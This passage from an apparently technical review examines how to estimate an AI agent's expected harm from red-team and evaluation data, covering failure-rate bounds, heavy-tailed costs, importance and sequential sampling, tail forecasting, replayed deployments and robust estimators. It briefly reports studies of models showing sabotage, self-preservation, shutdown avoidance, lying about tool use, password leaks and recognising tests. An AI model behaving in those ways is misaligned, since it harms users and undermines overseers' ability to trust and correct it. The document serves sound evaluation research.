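Suppose that n independent trials produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If no incident can cost more than $1 billion, the expected cost per trial is then below 0.1% of $1 billion, or $1 million.

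This bound is valid but of little practical use, because it covers the case where every failure costs $1 billion. In the running example (Pareto severity, θ = $1,000, α = 0.8), a $1 billion ceiling gives a mean severity of about $75,200, so a failure rate of 0.1% would cost about $75 per trial. Because no trial failed, the developer has no data on severity and cannot tell whether $75 or $1 million is closer to the truth.

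If the cost of a single incident has no ceiling, a finite set of trials can't put an upper bound on expected cost, because expected cost can be infinite even when the failure rate is very low. An agent that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure.

More generally, if each trial has a small probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in c/p trials is about e^(−c). *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an early paper on testing for catastrophic failures, gives this formula but puts the chance of missing every failure in 2/p trials above 50%. The formula gives e^(−2), or about 14%. Concern about missed failures is still justified, because most test sets are far smaller than 2/p for the failures that matter most. For example, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses and costs $1 billion adds $10,000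 to the expected cost of every use, but 3,000 trials have a 97% chance of missing it.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes similar calculations for eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would have an 81% chance of passing all 2,100. However, most of the suites are large enough that passing every prompt is good evidence against a failure rate of around 1%.

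These figures are valid only if the trials are independent, but testers often write many variants of the same prompt. If 3,000 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's approximate correction treats them as equivalent to about 880 independent prompts. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by an expert as a single trial if each attempt builds on the last.

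Failure rates can also be in the wrong unit for estimating expected cost. Kaur cites a test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. This gives a failure rate per prompt, but the expected cost per use depends on the rate per response, which nobody can calculate from the published figures.

### How many trials would bound the average cost?

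If some trials fail and the developer knows what each failure would cost, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of trials. For independent costs between 0 and a, the true mean exceeds the sample average by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²/a²). To keep this probability at or below δ, the developer needs

n ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

Uesato and colleagues used this formula to show why random testing is inefficient for heavy-tailed losses. With losses of up to $1 million, a tolerance of $100 and 95% confidence, random testing requires about 150 million trials. The number of trials grows with the square of the maximum loss, so losses of up to $10 million would require about 15 billion.

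The same inequality shows why average scores are much easier to estimate than average costs. After 100 trials, the margin at 95% confidence is about 12% of the range of possible results. On a scale from 1 to 10, that is 1.1 points, which is often small enough to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. For costs of up to $1 million, the margin is $122,000.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound because it uses only the range of the costs, so the bound has to hold even for a model that causes the maximum loss in half of all trials. If no trial fails, the 3/n bound meets the same $100 tolerance after about 30,000 trials. But a developer can't count on that, because an agent that fails on average once in 30,000 uses has only a 37% chance of completing that many trials without a failure.

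### Test prompts and real use

The calculations so far treat trials as a random sample of the situations an agent will meet in use. But red-teamers choose prompts they expect to cause failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that testers define the quantity an attack success rate estimates by choosing the attacks, the conditions and the criterion for success.

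*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests 25 rewrites of harmful queries and finds that small changes in wording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Kaur argues that failures could be concentrated on prompts that testers rarely try but users often write. A test that finds no failures therefore puts no limit on harm in deployment unless we assume something about how the test prompts relate to real use.

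Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared two ways of predicting how often a new model would misbehave. One used prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. The other replayed a representative sample of past conversations and had the new model write the next response. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold between releases, predictions from the selected prompts got the direction of the change right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 92% for predictions from the representative sample.

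Representative sampling can also underestimate or miss failures. In the largest error for GPT-5.4, the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Selecting prompts distorts the mix of severities as well as the failure rate. The table shows invented figures for an agent that handles payments.

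| Kind of use | Share of uses | Failure rate | Mean cost of a failure | Contribution to expected cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 98.99% | 0.01% | $200 | $0.02 |
| Attack by a customer | 1% | 5% | $2,000 | $1.00 |
| Bulk transfer | 0.01% | 1% | $5 million | $5.00 |

The agent fails in about 0.06% of uses, and its expected cost is about $6 per use. Suppose the testers simulate only attacks by customers. They find a failure rate of 5%, which is more than 80 times too high, and a mean severity of $2,000, when the mean in deployment is about $10,000. The severity is too low because the test leaves out bulk transfers, which account for only one failure in 600 but 83% of the expected cost.

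Multiplying the two test results gives $100 per trial, which is far too high. But if a failed bulk transfer cost $500 million on average, the true figure would be about $501 per use and the test would still give $100. The developer could correct for how the trials were selected by weighting each kind of use by its share of real use, as methods for estimating rare failures do, but only after testing every kind that matters. The share of attacks is also hard to know in advance because, as Srivastava notes, attackers respond to the system and its safeguards.

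### Where the severities come from

Red-team trials don't measure costs, so the developer has to impute them, which means assigning a cost to each failure from other evidence, such as scenarios, expert judgement or past claims. Any of these sources can leave out the tail.

To use a scenario, someone describes what would have happened after a failure and estimates the cost. But the same kind of failure can have very different consequences. An agent that deletes the wrong database might delete a test copy or a company's only record of its customers. If the developer in the running example prices every failure at the median of $2,380, the expected harm is $19 per use. This average would stabilize quickly, but only because the developer has removed all variation in severity.

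Adding a severe scenario doesn't help estimate average cost unless someone can say how likely it is. Srivastava recommends stress scenarios, which are used to test whether an organisation could withstand a particular severe loss. These don't need a probability, so they can't be used on their own to calculate an average.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, rely on expert judgement. For each quantity, experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. A fitting procedure turns these answers into a distribution with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, whose mean is

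(a + 4m + b) / 6.

If the fit gives a minimum of $1,000, a most likely value of $5,000 and a maximum of $1 million, the mean is about $170,000. Raising the maximum to $10 million raises the mean to about $1.7 million. When the range is this wide, the mean depends almost entirely on the maximum, which is probably what experts know least about. The distribution also gives no probability to costs above the maximum.

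Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average damage, not how much damage varies from one incident to another. They say that this probably underestimates the total risk when the distribution has a fat tail, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, applies the method to cyberattacks. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the risk from one type of ransomware attack. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the study's exact numbers.

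Past claims record real losses, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a review that found little data on rare but costly cyber events, partly because many organisations do not disclose breaches. Even complete records can contain no extreme losses. If 200 past claims followed the severity distribution of the running example, there would be a 45% chance that none exceeded $1 million.

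Suppose the developer then assigns each failed trial the cost of one of these 200 claims, picked at random. No assigned cost can exceed the largest past claim. With enough failures, the average assigned cost per failure will settle near the average of the 200 claims, whatever the true mean severity is.

### Evaluations that score frequency and severity

Some recent evaluations grade the severity of failures as well as counting them. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Anthropic that measures how often a chosen behaviour, such as sabotage or self-preservation, occurs and how severe it is. One AI model writes scenarios, simulates the users and software tools, and tries to elicit the behaviour. Another model, the judge, scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations, usually out of 100, that score 7 or more.

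The score measures how strongly the model showed the behaviour, not how much damage it would have done. A blatant attempt to sabotage a worthless file could score 10, while a subtler act of sabotage that would cost millions might score 6. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations, which supports using them to rank conversations and compare models. Even if none of 100 conversations scored 7 or more, the true frequency of such scores could be about 3%, and that would be the frequency in scenarios Bloom had designed to elicit the behaviour.

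*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) comes closer to measuring cost by grading what an agent did on a seven-level scale, from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions). The levels in between depend on whether the action was reversible, affected other people or gave someone new access.

This scale captured problems that the success rate missed. One defence, which removed dangerous tools, cut the measured success rate of attacks on GPT-4o mini from 40% to zero. But in one episode the agent leaked information by inviting the attacker to a calendar event, which the benchmark's success check did not cover. Another defence cut the success rate from 48% to 40%, while the number of episodes at the two highest levels rose from one to three. With so few episodes, this rise could easily be chance. If the defence had no effect on severe outcomes, at least three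 of the four severe episodes would still occur with the defence in place about 31% of the time.

Graders can also be least reliable for the worst outcomes. Owiredu-Ashley's three AI judges had an overall agreement score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but they scored every true L6 episode as L4. Agreement on the same measure was only 0.63 to 0.75 in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which uses other judge models and behaviours.

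Even if graders assigned every level correctly, the levels would not measure monetary cost. An email that reveals a lunch menu and one that reveals a customer database could both be L4, because both reach an outsider. Srivastava therefore advises against averaging levels and suggests estimating the probability of reaching a given level.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measures severity by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a model generates, and estimates the probability that a response exceeds a given length. A developer who knows the price of a token could turn these probabilities into a distribution of computing costs, but it would leave out any harm that the text itself caused. The probabilities also apply to artificial prompts generated by a fixed procedure, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them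 as estimates of how often such responses occur in deployment.

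## Do methods for estimating rare failures reach the costly tail?

A few thousand ordinary trials will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. Rare-event estimation makes failures more common in testing and then corrects the estimated rate to account for this. Other approaches extrapolate from near misses or replay very large numbers of real conversations. These methods can measure failure rates that ordinary testing cannot, but nearly all the published results give only the probability of failure, not how much harm the failures would cause.

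### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that a situation or response x occurs in real use, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. Instead of sampling from p, the tester samples from another distribution q, under which failures are more common. The failure probability can take two equivalent forms:

P(failure) = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × h(x).

The second form is an average under q, so the tester can estimate it from n samples x₁, …, xₙ drawn from q:

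estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The ratio w is the importance weight. If a harmful response is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

Uesato and colleagues used this method in 2018 on a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot. A typical version of the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts, which left hardly any failures to learn from, so they trained a failure predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often, and used it to choose difficult starting conditions. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, they needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of about 510,000 for the humanoid. The predictor works only if earlier versions fail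 in similar ways to the final one. If it underestimates the chance of some kind of failure, the estimated failure rate will often be too low.

Angell and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to language models. They estimated the probability that each of five safety-trained models would give a harmful answer to each of 313 harmful requests. As a baseline, they drew 10,000 answers per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its single most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times. For Phi-4, the figures were 1% and 27%.

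They then sampled from altered copies of the models that gave harmful answers more often, and weighted the results. The estimates matched the baseline with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of including no harmful answer.

The baseline is a weak check on the rarest failures. If the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 answers include no harmful one, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a baseline of zero from the comparison. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 would stay in the comparison only about 10% of the time, and its baseline would then be at least ten times too high. Their estimate for one request to Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm by direct sampling.

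These estimates measure how likely a harmful answer is, not how much damage it would do. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and any answer scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful. Each probability also applies to only one fixed request. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier work by Wu and Hilton, who estimated how often a rare output occurs across a distribution of prompts. Calculating expected harm per use requires the second kind of estimate, because users write many different prompts. The method of Angell and colleagues also requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason before answering.

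### Choosing trials for cost instead of frequency

The same derivation works for costs. If c(x) is the cost of x, the average of w(x)c(x) estimates the expected harm per use. But the best q may be very different.

The invented payments agent's failed bulk transfers account for one failure in 600 but 83% of the expected cost. If testers can choose the kind of use but not whether the agent fails, Uesato and colleagues proved that they can estimate the failure rate most precisely by choosing each situation in proportion to its share of real use times the square root of its failure probability. To estimate expected cost, they would also multiply by the cost of a failure, if all failures of one kind cost the same.

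| Kind of use | Share of real uses | Best share of trials for the failure rate | Best share of trials for the expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 98.99% | 81.5% | 3.5% |
| Attack by a customer | 1% | 18.4% | 7.9% |
| Bulk transfer | 0.01% | 0.08% | 88.6% |

Estimating the expected cost of about $6 per use with a standard error of 10% would take about 69 million ordinary trials. Sampling with the best mix for estimating the failure rate would reduce that to 8.4 million, and using the best mix for estimating cost would reduce it to about 8,700. So importance sampling can reach the costly tail, provided the developer knows roughly where it is and what failures there cost. Researchers who tune q to produce as many failures as possible will tend to undersample rare, expensive ones.

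No choice of q helps if the expected cost is infinite, because the weighted costs have the same mean as the original costs.

### Heavy-tailed weights

An importance-sampling estimate is an average, so it can fail to settle for the same reasons as an average of costs. Even when every result is 0 or 1, their weights can be heavy-tailed.

Suppose the quantity of interest follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, but the tester samples from an exponential distribution with mean 1/3. Neither distribution has a heavy tail. The weight of a sample x is e^(2x)/3, and

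P(weight > w) = (3w)^(−3/2) for w ≥ 1/3.

The weights follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5. Their mean is 1, as it must be when q covers everything p does, but their variance is infinite. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry simulated this case in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) and found that the estimates still jumped sharply after 100,000 draws. If the tester's distribution had a mean of 1/11, the weights would have α = 1.1. After 10,000 draws, the median average weight would be 36% too low, the same shortfall as for the average cost in the earlier example with that tail index.

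Vehtari and colleagues proposed a check for this problem. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights (the top 95 of 1,000, for example) and estimates its shape k, which equals 1/α for a power law. If k is below 0.5, the variance is finite. Between 0.5 and about 0.7, the weighted estimate is usable if the tester smooths the largest weights, replacing them with values expected from the fitted distribution. Above that, the estimate converges too slowly to be practical and its calculated margin of error is unreliable. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same thresholds. Vehtari and colleagues also recommend checking the weighted results, which matters here because costs can have a heavy tail even when the weights do not.

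The check can only use samples that the tester has drawn. Suppose the testers of the payments agent concentrate on attacks by customers, and bulk transfers make up one trial in 100,000, a tenth of their share in real use. A run of 10,000 trials then has a 90% chance of including no bulk transfers. If it includes none, the estimate would probably be close to $1 per use, with a small margin of error and no unusually large weights, although the true figure is about $6. A single failed bulk transfer would have a weight of 10 and add $5,000 to the average.

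A common precaution is to draw half of the trials from the real distribution p. Then q is at least half of p everywhere, so no weight can exceed 2. This rules out heavy-tailed weights, but it doesn't ensure that the testers see the costly failures. In the payments example, they would still have about a 60% chance of seeing no bulk transfer in 10,000 trials.

Long agent runs make the weights more variable, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, calculated how many samples are needed. Let L be the average of

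ln(p(x | failure) / q(x))

over the failures that occur in real use. If this logarithm does not vary too much from one failure to another, an estimate that is accurate relative to the true probability requires about e^L samples. Under ordinary sampling, q is the same as p, and e^L is 1/P(failure), as we would expect. If each step of an agent's run adds 0.1 to L, runs of 100 steps require about 22,000 samples, and runs of 200 steps require nearly 500 million. An altered agent that differs too much from the original can therefore be less useful than ordinary testing. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging convergence by the variance of the sampled values, which is how testers usually calculate a margin of error.

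### Sequential sampling

Sequential sampling approaches a rare event in stages. Let F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ be increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, with Fₘ as the target. Then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

Four stages with a probability of 10% each give an event a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tester can estimate each stage's probability from a moderate number of samples.

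Eshra and colleagues use this idea in RareTrap, a method for estimating how often a model produces very long or repetitive responses. It has four steps:

1. Send the model 1,000 prompts from a fixed random generator and rank the responses by severity.
2. Keep the 100 most severe, and use the lowest severity among them as the first threshold.
3. Generate 900 new prompts by randomly varying the ones kept, without letting the severity fall below the threshold.
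4. Raise the threshold and repeat until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target, then count the share that do.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, with a target length of 20,000 tokens, the stages were as follows.

| Stage | Threshold in tokens | Estimated share of prompts reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 10% |
| 2 | 1,719 | 1% |
| 3 | 8,118 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 0.034% |

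This took 3,700 runs. The same number of ordinary runs would have produced only about one response of that length. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four other test cases. In each case, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by these comparisons.

The estimates depend heavily on the prompt generator, so Eshra and colleagues warn against applying them to deployment. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, one generator gave a 54.5% chance of a response exceeding 20,000 tokens and another gave 0.93%. In the main experiments, they also stopped responses three tokens past the target, so the results don't distinguish a response that would have run to 100,000 tokens from one that would have ended at 20,003.

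RareTrap estimates the probability of reaching a given severity, which is closer to cost than a failure rate is. In principle, testers could replace length with simulated dollar losses. In the running example (Pareto severity, θ = $1,000, α = 0.8), four stages of 10% each would have thresholds of about $18,000, $316,000, $5.6 million and $100 million. Testers could estimate the probability of exceeding the last threshold with about 3,700 simulated incidents, and the area under the resulting exceedance curve would give the mean cost with each incident capped at $100 million. But this would work only if the simulator priced every incident correctly and small changes to a $300,000 incident sometimes turned it into a $5 million one.

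The second requirement is a problem for sequential sampling in general. An agent that works normally until it deletes a database may give no sign that it is getting closer to failure. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether a run failed, so they rejected sequential sampling for their own agents. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal score at each point in a response is the probability that the event will eventually happen. Before the response begins, that score is the probability the tester wants to estimate, so in practice testers have to use an imperfect substitute.

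*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also estimates a probability in stages, but the stages are within a single response. The method periodically shifts sampling towards partial responses that look more likely to end in the rare event. It samples only from the original model, so the tester does not have to build an altered one.

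### Forecasting from the highest scores

Importance sampling and sequential sampling have to produce the failures they measure. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous even during testing. Extreme-value forecasting avoids causing these failures by extrapolating from near misses.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the elicitation probability of each query, meaning the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will usually look safe if someone tries it once, but it is much closer to failing than a query with a probability of one in a billion. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

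ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

If p is the elicitation probability for the top one in n queries, −ln p falls as a power of n. Suppose −ln p is 10 for the top one in 100 queries and 5 for the top one in 1,000, so it halves with each tenfold increase in n. Then p is 0.005% for the top one in 100 and 0.7% for the top one in 1,000, and the forecast is 8% for one in 10,000 and 29% for one in 100,000. A developer could therefore predict that some query among 100,000 will cause the behaviour about 29% of the time, even if none of the 1,000 tested queries did so more than about 1% of the time.

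Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal model fitted to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

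If the average error and the 72% figure describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. The method did better on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, and assumed that both contained the same mix of queries.

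Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer by repeated sampling took a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with less compute. They reworded 309 requests 25 times each and used the estimates for 30% of the resulting queries to predict the highest risks among the rest. The predictions were close, but all the queries came from the same source.

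Such a forecast estimates how likely the worst query is to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment. Neither forecast includes the cost of a failure, so a $500 failure counts the same as a $500 million one.

Using dollar costs as the scores would not work, because the straight line assumes an exponential tail. In the running example, one incident in 100 costs more than $316,000, and one in 1,000 costs more than $5.6 million. A straight line through these two points gives about $16 million for one in 100,000, but the true figure is $1.8 billion. Using the logarithm of cost would make the line straight, but its slope would depend on the tail index, which is hard to estimate from a few losses.

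### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum found three sources of error in these forecasts. The first is random noise in the highest scores, which usually makes a forecast based on ten scores too high. The second is the shape of the tail. The forecast tends to be too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter. The third is a test set that happens to contain no examples of a rare, high-risk kind of input, which makes the forecast too low, possibly by a lot.

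For real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast of the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models tested. The models ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

One proposal is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. Each training step randomly splits a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, uses the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error. Because the split keeps changing, the model has to become predictable across the whole set of inputs.

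In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training the model for predictability cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Correcting the forecast afterwards, or training the model only to leak less, cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated maze with rare traps, training for predictability cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to perform well. When Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecasts afterwards, the factor was 52 with predictability training and 26 with ordinary training.

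A model can become more predictable without becoming safer. In an early version of the password experiment, training reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any training signal that would raise a risk score. With this restriction, training also reduced the worst-case risk.

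In the maze, the risk score is the agent's expected regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best possible route. The method can therefore handle amounts of loss as well as probabilities. A developer could in principle use each task's expected dollar cost as the score, but would need a good estimate of that cost for every training task. The method would still forecast the expected cost of the worst task rather than the average cost of all tasks. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on artificial tasks, and tested them only on kinds of input that had appeared in training. They also warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may learn to fail in ways the score does not measure.

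### Replaying real conversations

The methods described so far mostly use prompts written by testers or other models. Williams and colleagues replay past conversations, which is much closer to actual use. They call this method deployment simulation.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about tool use and producing forbidden sexual content, with the rates observed after release. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

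For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 where rates changed at least 1.5-fold. Its largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

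Replayed conversations are also less likely to look like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged about 5% of both real and replayed conversations, compared with nearly all conventional test runs. For coding agents, they had another model simulate the software tools' responses, using the original conversation and a copy of the code. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

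This realism could help estimate severity. If a simulated agent tries to delete a customer's database, the records may show how large and important that database was, which an invented test account cannot. But Williams and colleagues counted kinds of misbehaviour without estimating their cost, so their results are probabilities too.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The payments agent fails on a bulk transfer about once in a million uses, so a replay of this size would probably miss the failures that account for most of its expected cost. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay risky conversations more often and correct for the bias, which would be importance sampling. To measure the costly tail, a developer would also need to know which conversations could lead to large losses. Old conversations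 may not include tasks that only the new model can do.

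## Can a better estimator than the average recover the expected harm?

Suppose a developer has put a dollar cost on every failure in a sample. The developer could estimate the mean severity with the plain average or with a robust estimator, which is much less sensitive to a single extreme cost. Robust estimators can work well for heavy-tailed costs, but only if the mean is finite.

### Three robust estimators

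Take nine failures with these costs, in the order in which they occurred:

$1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $1,000, $4,000, $10,000, $2,000, $2,000, $500,000.

Their average is about $58,000, nearly all of it from the last failure.

The trimmed mean discards a set share of the largest and smallest costs and averages the rest. Without the largest cost and one of the smallest, the other seven average about $3,400.

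Median of means splits the costs into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. Splitting the nine costs into three blocks of three gives averages of $2,000, $5,000 and $168,000, so the estimate is $5,000.

Catoni's estimator keeps every cost but limits its influence. The plain average is the number y for which the differences Xᵢ − y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator is the y for which the sum of ψ(a(Xᵢ − y)) is zero, where ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x). The contribution of a very large difference therefore grows only logarithmically. The constant a depends on the standard deviation σ, which the developer must supply. In *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) call a = √(2/(nσ²)) a reasonable choice. For the nine costs, this gives an estimate of about $19,000 if the developer assumes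 σ is $10,000, and about $48,000 if the assumed σ is $100,000.

If the variance is finite, these estimators have much better guarantees than the plain average at high confidence. At 99.9% confidence, the results that Lugosi and Mendelson collect give a margin of error of about 32σ/√n for the plain average, 15σ/√n for median of means with 56 blocks, and 3.9σ/√n for Catoni's estimator in a large sample. At 95% confidence, median of means has a weaker guarantee than the plain average.

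Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, also treat costs with a finite mean and an infinite variance. They assume that the mean of |X|^(1+ε) is finite for some ε between 0 and 1, which for a Pareto distribution requires 1 + ε < α. Catoni's estimator has no guarantee here, because it needs a finite variance and a known bound on it. A version of the trimmed mean works if the developer knows a bound on the mean of |X|^(1+ε). Median of means doesn't need a known bound to produce an estimate, though calculating its margin of error does. With probability 1 − δ, its error is at most of order

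(ln(1/δ) / n)^(ε/(1+ε)).

The plain average's guaranteed error shrinks at the same rate as n grows, and Lugosi and Mendelson give a theorem that no estimator can improve on that rate in general. For a tail index just above 1.1, halving the error therefore still takes about 2,000 times as much data. Median of means does better in its dependence on δ, the chance of an error larger than the guaranteed margin. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% multiplies that margin by about 35 for the plain average, but by only about 1.08 for median of means.

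This protection is mostly against estimates that are far too high, but most samples of heavy-tailed costs give estimates that are too low. In the earlier example with α = 1.1 and a true mean of $11,000, the plain average of a million incidents is typically about $8,400. If the developer splits the million into 100 blocks of 10,000, the median-of-means estimate will be close to the median value of a single block's average, which is about $7,000. The robust estimate is usually further below the true mean than the plain average is, so it makes the agent look safer.

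### When the mean is infinite

If α is 1 or less, none of these guarantees applies. Trimming a fixed share of the data and taking the median of means with a fixed block size still produce stable numbers as the developer adds data. The table shows the values they approach in the running example (Pareto severity, θ = $1,000, α = 0.8).

| Method | Estimate after a very large number of incidents |
|---|---|
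| Trim 1% from each end | $8,800 |
| Trim 0.1% from each end | $18,500 |
| Trim 0.01% from each end | $36,000 |
| Median of means, blocks of 100 | $15,000 |
| Median of means, blocks of 10,000 | $55,000 |
| Median of means, blocks of 1 million | $180,000 |

The expected harm is infinite, so every figure in the table reflects a setting that the developer chose. A 1% trimmed mean measures the average cost of failures after removing the least costly 1% and the most costly 1%, but nearly all the expected harm comes from the failures it discards.

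The guarantees also require the trimmed share to shrink as the sample grows. In the version Lugosi and Mendelson analyse, at 95% confidence, the upper cut-off is roughly the 27th-largest cost in one half of the sample, whatever the sample size. With α = 0.8, an estimate that follows this rule grows like n^0.25, as the plain average does.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap is a common way to calculate a margin of error for an estimate without assuming a bell curve. The analyst draws n costs at random, with replacement, from the n observed costs and averages them. After thousands of repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval.

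With the nine costs above, about 35% of resamples leave out the $500,000 failure and average around $3,000. Another 39% include it once and average about $58,000, and 19% include it twice and average about $114,000. The interval runs from roughly $2,000 to $170,000. If the worst failure had cost $5 million instead, the upper end would be about $1.7 million.

This dependence on one cost fades as the sample grows if the variance is finite, but persists if it is infinite, because repeats of the largest cost can dominate the resampled totals. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) credits this explanation to Hall and the proof that the bootstrap fails to Athreya (1987). *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) reports that the bootstrap distribution stays random in the limit, so two developers with equally large samples from the same agent would calculate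 different margins of error, however large the samples were. A variant that randomly flips the signs of deviations from the average has the same defect. The 2016 paper offers a semiparametric replacement for the bootstrap, but it too assumes a finite mean.

### Bahadur and Savage's theorem

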